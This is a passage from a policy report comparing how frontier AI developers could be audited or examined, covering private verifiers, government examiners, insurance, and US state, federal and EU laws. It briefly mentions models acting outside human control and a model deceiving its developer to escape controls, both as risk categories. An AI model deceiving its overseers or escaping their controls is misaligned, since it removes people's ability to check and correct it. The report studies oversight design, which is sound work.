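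Independence rules make the small number of frontier developers a bigger problem. In other fields, such rules typically treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each one below 15%. Even an auditor that worked for all five frontier developers would exceed that limit if it had no other clients, because each would provide 20% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve other AI companies or do other kinds of work.

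Other remedies would enlarge the market. Ball expects some private bodies to specialise, for instance in start-ups that modify existing models or in robotics. Hadfield and Clark want a global market, limits on any one regulator's share of it, and rules that make it easier to switch regulators. A global market would bring in Chinese developers, but Brundage and colleagues warn that data laws and export controls may keep foreign auditors out on both sides.

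The argument about attracting investment is therefore more convincing for testing tools than for audits of whole companies. A firm with a good method for getting past a model's safeguards could sell its services to the many businesses that build products on frontier models, but far fewer customers need an auditor to find out whether a manager skipped a safety test on an unreleased model.

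## Mixed designs and mandatory insurance

Government examiners and private auditors can divide the work of overseeing a company. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, then sketched options for AI security ranging from government inspection to self-regulation. In one intermediate option, a private assessor periodically audits the developer, and a federal programme decides whether agencies may use its models. The researchers expect this to produce less security than direct government enforcement, at less cost to the industry. They attribute the weakness to the scheme being voluntary rather than to its use of private assessors, since a developer that doesn't want federal customers can ignore the scheme.

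### A blueprint in three phases

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that asked the Senate in September for binding government standards, also proposes a mixed design. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It divides the work into five kinds of risk: weapons (such as biological and nuclear), hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control.

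In the first phase of ARI's plan, government does all the examining. Its staff test the models, and a standing team, like those the Federal Reserve has at the largest banks, examines each developer's safety practices. ARI starts here because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. In the second phase, the developer also chooses a government-accredited verifier for each kind of risk, so two separate examiners check its compliance. In the third, two private verifiers check compliance, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by government. A kind of risk moves to the next phase only when an official certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers exist for it, so hacking could reach the third phase while loss of control stayed in the first.

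Government never delegates adequacy reviews. It also keeps a share of the compliance examinations for every kind of risk, even in the third phase, so that its staff keep up with the technology and can reproduce a verifier's work. ARI expects government to run short of time before it runs short of skill. This partly answers Weil's objection that a government expert enough to police private verifiers hardly needs them, because ARI would build the expert body first and use verifiers to handle the volume of work. The drawback is that the blueprint saves government very little hiring, and none at the start.

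The assigned verifier lets the regulator compare two reports. In the invented case, suppose the developer's chosen verifier reports that the safety team ran the test, but the assigned one finds an empty log. Under the blueprint, that disagreement leads to a review and possibly a government examination, and a verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. A lenient verifier would risk being contradicted by another report that same year, as well as being exposed by a later disaster. The comparison won't help if both verifiers use the same weak method.

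ARI would also send all fees through a fund run by the regulator. A developer then couldn't hold back payment from a verifier that annoyed it, but it could still choose a different one next time, so the fund does little about the chosen verifier's wish to be chosen again. Assignment deals with that more directly. (A field experiment with pollution auditors in India tested a similar combination of assigned auditors and central payment.)

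A cap would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. ARI leaves the figure open so that it can suit the size of the market. That is sensible when there may be only five customers, but a looser cap would let a verifier depend more on one developer. Verifiers and government teams would both have to rotate, which is also harder in a small market. If only three verifiers can assess hacking risk and two are already working on a developer, rotation can bring in only one new firm.

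Unlike Ball's proposal, ARI's would not protect developers that pass verification from lawsuits. Verifiers could have some protection while the government also examines the same risks, but would lose it once their examinations became the main check on those risks.

### Swiss bank audits

Switzerland has long used hired auditors as part of bank supervision. A bank chooses and pays an audit firm, which reports to the financial regulator, FINMA. The firm submits an assessment of the bank's risks on a standard form within four months of the end of the financial year, and the audit that follows depends on those risks, according to FINMA's *Auditing of banks and securities firms*. FINMA itself can examine a bank only when this is necessary because of the bank's economic importance, the complexity of the question or the approval of an internal model.

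The system came under scrutiny after Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (2026), which explains a draft reform of the banking law, accepts that conflicts of interest are inherent when banks hire and pay their auditors. But it doesn't blame the collapse on auditors missing the problems. FINMA had itself found unclear responsibilities, weak leadership and poor risk management at Credit Suisse over many years, and its repeated warnings to the bank hadn't led to a lasting fix. The department concludes that clearer rules and wider powers would have let FINMA intervene more effectively. FINMA (2026) supports the reform and says it decided to seek new powers in early 2022, over a year before the collapse.

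The obvious remedy was for FINMA to hire the auditors itself. The International Monetary Fund had recommended this, as FINMA (2024) noted when it said it would welcome an investigation. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *The Federal Council's parameters for amendments to the Banking Act* (2025) acknowledged that direct hiring could do more for auditors' independence than any other measure, but the government rejected it because FINMA would regularly have to award about 1,000 contracts under public procurement law. The government also decided against replacing the auditors of systemically important banks with FINMA staff. This would have required about 100 more full-time posts, which the government expected to be hard to fill, and FINMA would have lost the audit firms' expertise and international connections.

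The government chose milder measures and then weakened them. In 2025 it planned to make banks change their audit firm every ten years and to have FINMA approve the choice annually. After companies complained about the cost, the 2026 draft extended the period to 14 years and dropped the annual approval. FINMA would still approve each new audit firm, and could stop a bank from changing firms to escape a strict audit. It would also gain the right to inspect any bank at any time. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse opposes even mandatory rotation unless there is convincing evidence that it helps. The government published the draft in August and planned to take comments until 19 November 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). Parliament would then have to pass the changes.

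FINMA has not waited for them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it was reorganising, partly so that it could do more on-site reviews itself.

The Swiss objection to direct hiring mostly does not apply to frontier AI. An agency that hired one auditor for each of five developers would award five contracts, or 25 if it hired a separate auditor for each of ARI's five kinds of risk. The objection to replacing auditors with officials is more applicable, since 100 posts is about what five developers would need if their teams of examiners were as large as those at the largest American banks. The power to block a change of auditor would cost very little in either case.

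A separate Swiss authority, the FAOA, inspects the audit firms. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) covers 24 regulatory audits at seven firms, with an average of 0.7 problems per file, down from 1.5 a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but with so few files, some of it could be due to a different selection.

### Skilled-person reviews in Britain

British financial regulators can order a private review by an outside expert, known in law as a "skilled person", when something worries them, instead of requiring a review every year. The regulator decides what the expert will look into, and the firm pays. According to its *Skilled person reviews*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can approve an expert the firm proposes or hire one itself, in which case it assesses the candidates for conflicts of interest.

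The FCA usually lets the firm choose the expert. *Skilled person reports 2025/26* shows that the FCA ordered 31 reviews that year and appointed the expert itself in only five. Twelve of the reviews concerned financial crime, and eight concerned controls and risk management. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost an average of £2.5 million each. Of the 31 reviews, 27 were at firms that have no dedicated supervision team and that the FCA instead supervises alongside similar businesses. A regulator can evidently use this power to examine a company it doesn't normally watch closely.

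In the invented case, an AI agency with this power could have acted in April, as soon as the two employees came forward. The agency would write the question itself, so it could ask whether the safety team had run the test and whether the test was any good. A yearly compliance audit might not cover the test's quality. The agency would need enough experts to ask a sensible question and judge the answer, but not a permanent team at every developer. The cost would be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

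This approach depends on somebody suspecting a problem first, though. If the two employees had said nothing, the agency would have had no reason to order the review. ARI's blueprint combines scheduled examinations with extra ones that a safety incident or a whistleblower can prompt.

### Public inspectors for private auditors

ARI and Brundage et al. both want a public body to check AI auditors the way the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and some members of Congress have since tried to abolish it. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Audit firms must register with the board, which inspects them every year or every three years by reviewing a selection of their audits to see whether the auditors had enough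 evidence for their conclusions.

Part of this work resembles a compliance review of a safety framework. Besides checking a company's accounts, auditors may give an opinion on its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate. By 2010 the board was worried that too many companies with seriously wrong accounts were getting clean opinions on their controls, and it told its inspectors to look harder at the evidence. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared changes across audit firms with different inspection results. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. This is consistent with inspection making auditors less willing to overlook a client's problems.

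Inspection can also make later audits worse. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes research by Daniel Aobdia, who analysed the board's inspection data while working there. Firms spent more hours on a client and did better work after inspectors criticised their audit, but spent fewer hours and did worse work after an audit passed. An AI regulator might reduce this decline by inspecting some audits again soon after they pass.

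Inspection may improve even the work that inspectors never see. The board began inspecting foreign audit firms with American-listed clients in 2005. Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* found that financial reporting then improved among all of those firms' clients, including companies outside the board's jurisdiction. More frequent inspection also seems to help. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* linked annual inspection of small and midsize audit firms to more rigorous audits than inspection every three years.

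Together these studies are fairly good evidence that public inspection improves client-paid audits. But they compare audit firms under more and less inspection, so they don't show whether government examiners would have done better than either group. The board deliberately picks risky audits to inspect, so its deficiency rates don't represent audits in general, as NACD, an association of company directors, points out. Auditors also complain that many "deficiencies" are differences of professional judgment. That complaint would be harder to dismiss in AI, where the standards are much less settled.

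Researchers can at least check inspectors' findings against what happens later. Zhang and Gunny's *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* uses measures such as how often companies have to correct their published accounts. Thousands of listed companies publish accounts every year, and some turn out to be wrong, but a handful of AI developers will produce far fewer known errors to check against.

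### Insurance instead of certification

In an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil proposes replacing client-paid certification with compulsory liability insurance. The developer would pay the insurer, just as it pays a hired verifier, but the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss that uses up all of it. The insurer should expect to pay $20 million a year on average. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so it could afford to send in its own experts and charge less if the developer made the changes they recommended. A rival could offer a cheaper policy without checking the safeguards, but it would then have to expect the full $20 million a year in losses. A lenient certifier would not have to pay for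 such losses unless someone could sue it.

The incentive works slowly. If the chance of a claim is 2% a year, a careless insurer has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and by then its managers may have collected their bonuses and left. Regulators would also have to make sure the insurer kept enough capital to pay claims.

An insurer may also have reasons to invest in safety that an individual developer lacks. A LawAI blog post, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their protection, whereas a company that insures the whole street pays fewer claims when fires don't spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could profit from safety research that helped all of them.

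All this depends on developers being liable. Noema argues that under current American law they are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI has few well-established precautions. An insurer that expects a developer to win most lawsuits has little reason to inspect it, so mandatory insurance would probably need stricter liability as well.

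### Risks that insurers can't price or pay for

Insurers are already nervous about much more ordinary AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box".

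CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes most of the retreat to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safety measures customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. CSIS therefore wants licensed verification organisations and a database of incidents alongside insurance. Fortune's commentary on the FRONTIER Act likewise predicts that independent verification will make insurance possible. If both are right, insurance can't simply replace auditors.

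Weil's side can reasonably reply that if developers can't operate without a policy, insurers can refuse to sell one until they get access, whereas cyber insurance was voluntary. The access would help with risks that experts know how to measure. It would help much less with the chance that a new model escapes its developer's control, because that risk has no claims history and there is no agreed way to estimate it.

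The small number of developers is also a problem for insurers. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* gives the example of an insurer that charges £100 to cover a 10% chance of a flood and pays out £600 if the flood happens. If the floods are unrelated, an insurer with ten policies has about a 26% chance of paying out more than it took in, and one with 100 policies has about a 2% chance. An insurer of frontier AI developers could sell perhaps five policies, and the risks are related because developers use similar methods and may share the same weaknesses.

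An insurer whose policy has a $1 billion limit pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. It has a reason to prevent accidents that reach the limit, and many of the same precautions would make worse ones less likely. But it has no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that only stops a $1 billion accident from becoming a $1 trillion one. For the most extreme risks, Weil too would rely on public oversight.

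Several proposals aim to make private money cover larger losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do, and would have good reason to monitor their competitors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Government could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence. The money would be available even after a huge loss, when an ordinary insurer might be unable to pay, but investors would still need someone to tell them how likely the disaster was.

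Trout (2024) would have government act as the insurer. Developers above a computing threshold would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk as modelled by independent experts. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. For losses on that scale, the fee could only discourage dangerous training and raise money for safety research. Its effect on behaviour would depend on how government set it. Trout recommends tying it to effective compute, a measure of computing power that adjusts for improvements in algorithms. If that were the only input, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large training runs. To charge the careless one more, the agency would need someone to inspect how each developer manages its risks.

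## What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union chose

Three American states and the European Union now have laws aimed at frontier developers, and none of these laws places government examiners inside a company. California and New York mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly private audit. The EU gives a public body, the AI Office, power to investigate models, and developers can face heavy fines.

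### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, went further than any of the state laws that followed. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut its model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

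The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, but a new nine-member public body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved binding rules for the audits. Because the bill prohibited unreasonable risk, an auditor checking compliance would probably have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. That is much closer to an adequacy review than anything a state has enacted since.

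Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. This is a complaint about which models the bill covered, not about who would check them. (The size threshold survived anyway, since SB 53 uses the same 10^26 operations.)

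### How SB 53 lost its audits

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Even so, the analysis mentions annual audits from 2030, which the bill included at one stage.

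The Assembly removed the audit requirement from Senate Bill 53 late in the process, when it rewrote the bill on 5 September 2025. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the new version lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audits. Newsom approved the bill on 29 September (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

It is less clear why they disappeared. Politics is a likelier explanation than the experts' advice, since independent third-party evaluation was one of the group's main recommendations, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Technology companies had fought compulsory audits as too burdensome, and the bill's supporters needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed their last attempt.

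Under California's enacted law, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53's approach as a way to deal with uncertainty. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own risk management but makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. The researchers say this also lets government verify what companies claim, but they think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

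SB 53 currently relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. In the invented case, the developer broke its own framework by using the model before the safety team had run the test, and SB 53 makes that punishable. But no official or auditor would routinely check whether the test had been run. California would probably find out only if one of the two employees reported it, or if the model later caused an incident that the developer had to disclose.

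### New York's new office

New York also dropped audits from its RAISE Act, apparently before the governor became involved. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in both California and New York, but neither law kept the requirement. The New York legislature passed its bill in June 2025. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes that version as requiring an annual review of the developer's safety protocol and mentions no outside audit.

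New York's June bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December. She had already agreed changes with the legislature on the grounds that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

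The amendments also changed who receives the developers' reports. The original bill sent them to the attorney general, who could have read the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Developers must keep the unredacted version of anything they publish for five years, but the act's transparency rules don't give the office a matching right to read it.

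On paper, a bank supervisor looks like a natural home for continuing examination of AI companies. But the duties in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mostly involve reading what developers send:

- Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
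- The office reviews the incident reports, can pass them to other agencies, and publishes an annual report from 2028 with anonymised information about them.

The act's reporting and enforcement sections don't authorise the office to enter a developer's premises, interview its staff or order it to change a safeguard. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement, but for more serious violations the attorney general has to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

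Its funding is more like a bank supervisor's. Large developers share the full cost of administering the act through a levy, so the office doesn't have to rely on the state's general budget. It can also write rules. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that these could include further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. The office could therefore demand better reports over time without going back to the legislature, but it would almost certainly need new powers to become an examiner.

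In the invented case, the office might have received a summary by the summer that included the model's high hacking score from March. But the developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, so the summary would not cover a test that nobody ran. The two employees would also be worse off than in California, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

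Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The politics had changed considerably since SB 1047. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, that the Senate passed it almost unanimously, and that OpenAI endorsed it.

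The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The definition of a large developer is the same as California's. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will pass the computing threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of companies needing an audit will be much smaller, since one company can train many models and some companies will fall below the revenue threshold.

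Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, within limits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The act does not require the developer to change auditors periodically or limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The developer also remains free to hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

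The auditor gets access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of documents the developer published in redacted form. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" should cover the test logs and access records from the invented case. It is less clear whether it covers interviews with the manager and the engineers, or hands-on testing of the model. An auditor refused either could argue that the evidence is insufficient, but would be relying on a general phrase.

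The audit is mostly a compliance review. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe ten subjects, such as capability thresholds and the risks of internal use, but the act doesn't set the thresholds or a tolerable level of risk, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

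The review could be tougher in one respect, because the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have enough authority. If the safety team in the invented case ran its test badly because a manager had allowed it only an afternoon, the auditor could criticise that arrangement even if the framework had no rule on how long a test should take. But the act doesn't define "internal controls", so a cautious auditor might write much less.

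Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no provision explicitly gives a state body the right to the full report. The drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes hold one, because the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. But the act does not say clearly how officials would obtain one without the developer's cooperation or a lawsuit.

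An official who suspects that an Illinois audit was superficial will have to judge it from a version that the audited company has edited. This weakness was avoidable, since California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the whole report.

The auditor can recommend improvements but cannot order them. If the developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. Developers may worry more about bad publicity from a critical report than about the fine.

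Illinois also charges large developers a levy to cover the cost of running the act, so they pay both the auditor and the state. It has tried to protect the audits from weaker federal rules. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following a federal law that the state has approved, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Congress could still override the act.

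### Audits without audit standards

The trade association NetChoice asked Illinois lawmakers to delete the audit clause. Its main objection, in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), was that the bill required something that didn't exist. Audits have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written such standards for frontier model safety, and no organization certifies the auditors. Nobody was qualified to do the audits, yet a company could face penalties of up to $3 million for not getting one.

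NetChoice is right that standards are missing, and the Illinois act doesn't assign anyone to write them. SB 1047's board would have written them. But "impossible" is too strong. Checking whether a safety team ran a test before engineers used a model doesn't require a settled science of AI risk, and METR had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports before the bill passed. The objection is stronger for the internal controls assessment, where two competent auditors could reasonably use quite different criteria.

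Some of the testimony also concerns tests that don't appear in the text the legislature later considered. NetChoice complained that no auditor could tell whether a developer had avoided "unreasonable catastrophic risk" or caused a child severe emotional distress. Dropping those tests made the auditor's job more manageable, but it also took away the legal basis for asking whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

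Legislators have mostly responded to the shortage of auditors by delaying the audit requirements. SB 1047 would have required audits starting about 16 months after the legislature passed it. The draft of SB 53 allowed more than four years, and Illinois allowed about 18 months. The Illinois deadline at least gives auditing firms future customers to prepare for, which a voluntary scheme can't guarantee.

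### Voluntary verifiers in California, Connecticut and Virginia

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois and is preparing to approve auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813, the bill to create IVOs, on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. Weil is wrong that the bill failed, but right that the proposal to protect developers from lawsuits did not become law.

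Amendments of 24 August considerably narrowed the bill, removing a planned state commission on AI standards and instructions for the state to develop minimum safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed these changes in a letter. The remaining text sets up a system for recognising auditors. By the start of 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an organisation has to show to become an IVO and when it can lose that status. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

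The law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at its clients, so the state may learn nothing about the developers from these reports.

Developers may still have a legal reason to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the defendant's audit under a standard identified through the new scheme is relevant but doesn't decide the case. The Business Software Alliance worries that this will push companies to get audits as a legal defense and make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. That could happen, though a modest advantage in court seems unlikely to persuade a developer with something serious to hide to undergo an audit. OpenAI is a member of the alliance but supported the bill, Xinhua reports.

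A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without joining a public register, and people will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors to the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the register won't by itself require any frontier developer to be audited.

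The legislature also relaxed AB 1405's independence rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only prohibits seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may therefore be tempted to write a favorable report, then pursue a job once it is finished.

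Connecticut offers a bigger legal benefit. Under a law it passed in spring 2026, its consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Weil says certification will help companies in court without shielding them completely. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether an IVO system is feasible and what effect it would have, which is close to what NetChoice suggested for Illinois.

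These schemes could produce useful experience, but developers can choose not to take part, a weakness that Mitch, Malone and colleagues identified in voluntary security assessments. Illinois and California would be stronger together, because Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but has no system for approving them, while California will have approved auditors that no developer is required to use. An Illinois developer is free to hire a California IVO, and that might become the easiest way to show that its auditor is competent.

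### The EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act relies more on public officials. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The EU's duties apply to the risk itself, so the Commission can find that a developer's measures were not good enough. Under the American state laws, a developer that follows a weak framework has still complied with the main requirement. The EU is therefore the only one of these jurisdictions where a public body conducts something like an adequacy review.

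The AI Office, part of the European Commission, first asks the developer for documents and information. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The developer has to provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, which can include source code.

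The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. They may well come from the same small pool that an Illinois developer would hire from, but the Commission selects them, as the British FCA sometimes does with skilled persons, so an expert who wants more work from the Commission has no reason to please the developer.

After investigating, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

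These powers don't amount to continuous supervision. The AI Office has no resident inspectors, and most of the act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The developer in the invented case was using its model only internally. If it planned a European release, the office would have grounds to ask questions, but if it intended to keep the model in-house, the act might not apply. The American laws, despite their weaknesses, explicitly cover internal use.

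A voluntary Code of Practice explains some of the developers' duties in more detail, and developers can sign it to show how they meet them. Most of the leading Western developers have signed at least its safety chapter, although Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks, and a report on each covered model by the time they release it. European officials therefore regularly receive documents to examine, including much that the public doesn't see.

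Signatories also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The developer chooses these evaluators, and they mostly test models, so they are unlikely to discover that a manager ignored an internal rule. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it made a genuine early effort to find qualified people and failed. The second exception answers NetChoice's objection, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard.

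The model rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. For models released before the rules applied, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had promised leniency in the first year to signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment. The effectiveness of its powers now depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and political backing to use them.

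### The choices compared

The table compares the vetoed bill and the four laws that cover frontier developers directly on the five design questions. It leaves out the voluntary IVO schemes, in which a developer can choose not to have an examiner.

| Law | Who examines? | Who selects the examiner? | Who pays? | Who sees the findings? | Who can order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Private auditor, every year, under state audit rules | Developer | Developer, by fee | Developer in full; attorney general in full on request; public in redacted form | A court, if the attorney general sued |
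| California SB 53 | Nobody routinely; officials receive reports | No examiner to select | The state pays for its own work | Public sees frameworks and model reports; officials see incident reports | No agency directly; attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody routinely; a financial services office reviews reports | The state staffs the office | Large developers, by levy | The office and agencies it shares with; public sees anonymised incident information | No agency directly; attorney general can seek fines |
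| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor, every year from 2028 | Developer | Developer, by fee, plus a levy for the state's costs | Developer in full; state and public in redacted form | No agency directly; attorney general can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its appointed experts, when it investigates; outside evaluators under the Code | The Commission; the developer for evaluators under the Code | The EU for its own evaluations; the developer for those under the Code | AI Office and developer; public sees some summaries | The Commission |

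## What the US Congress and the White House have proposed

No federal law requires frontier developers to submit to government examiners or private auditors. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would change that. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The White House has acted more quickly by getting six companies to agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, although they are not legally required to do so.

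### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in early June. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would do more harm than the rest did good.

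In some ways the draft was broader than the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft didn't require a catastrophe to come from a single incident. Ten separate attacks that each killed ten people with a model's help would fall outside California's definition but could have fallen within the draft's. Under the draft, a safety incident could also count as critical before anyone was hurt. But the draft's list of critical incidents left out a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, which the state laws include.

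Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part about frontier developers into a bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as backers. The bill's requirements increase with the developer's size. They include risk-management frameworks, incident reports, independent audits and model cards (short documents describing what a model can do), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Commerce Department official would license the private verifiers who conduct the audits. The government could also suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

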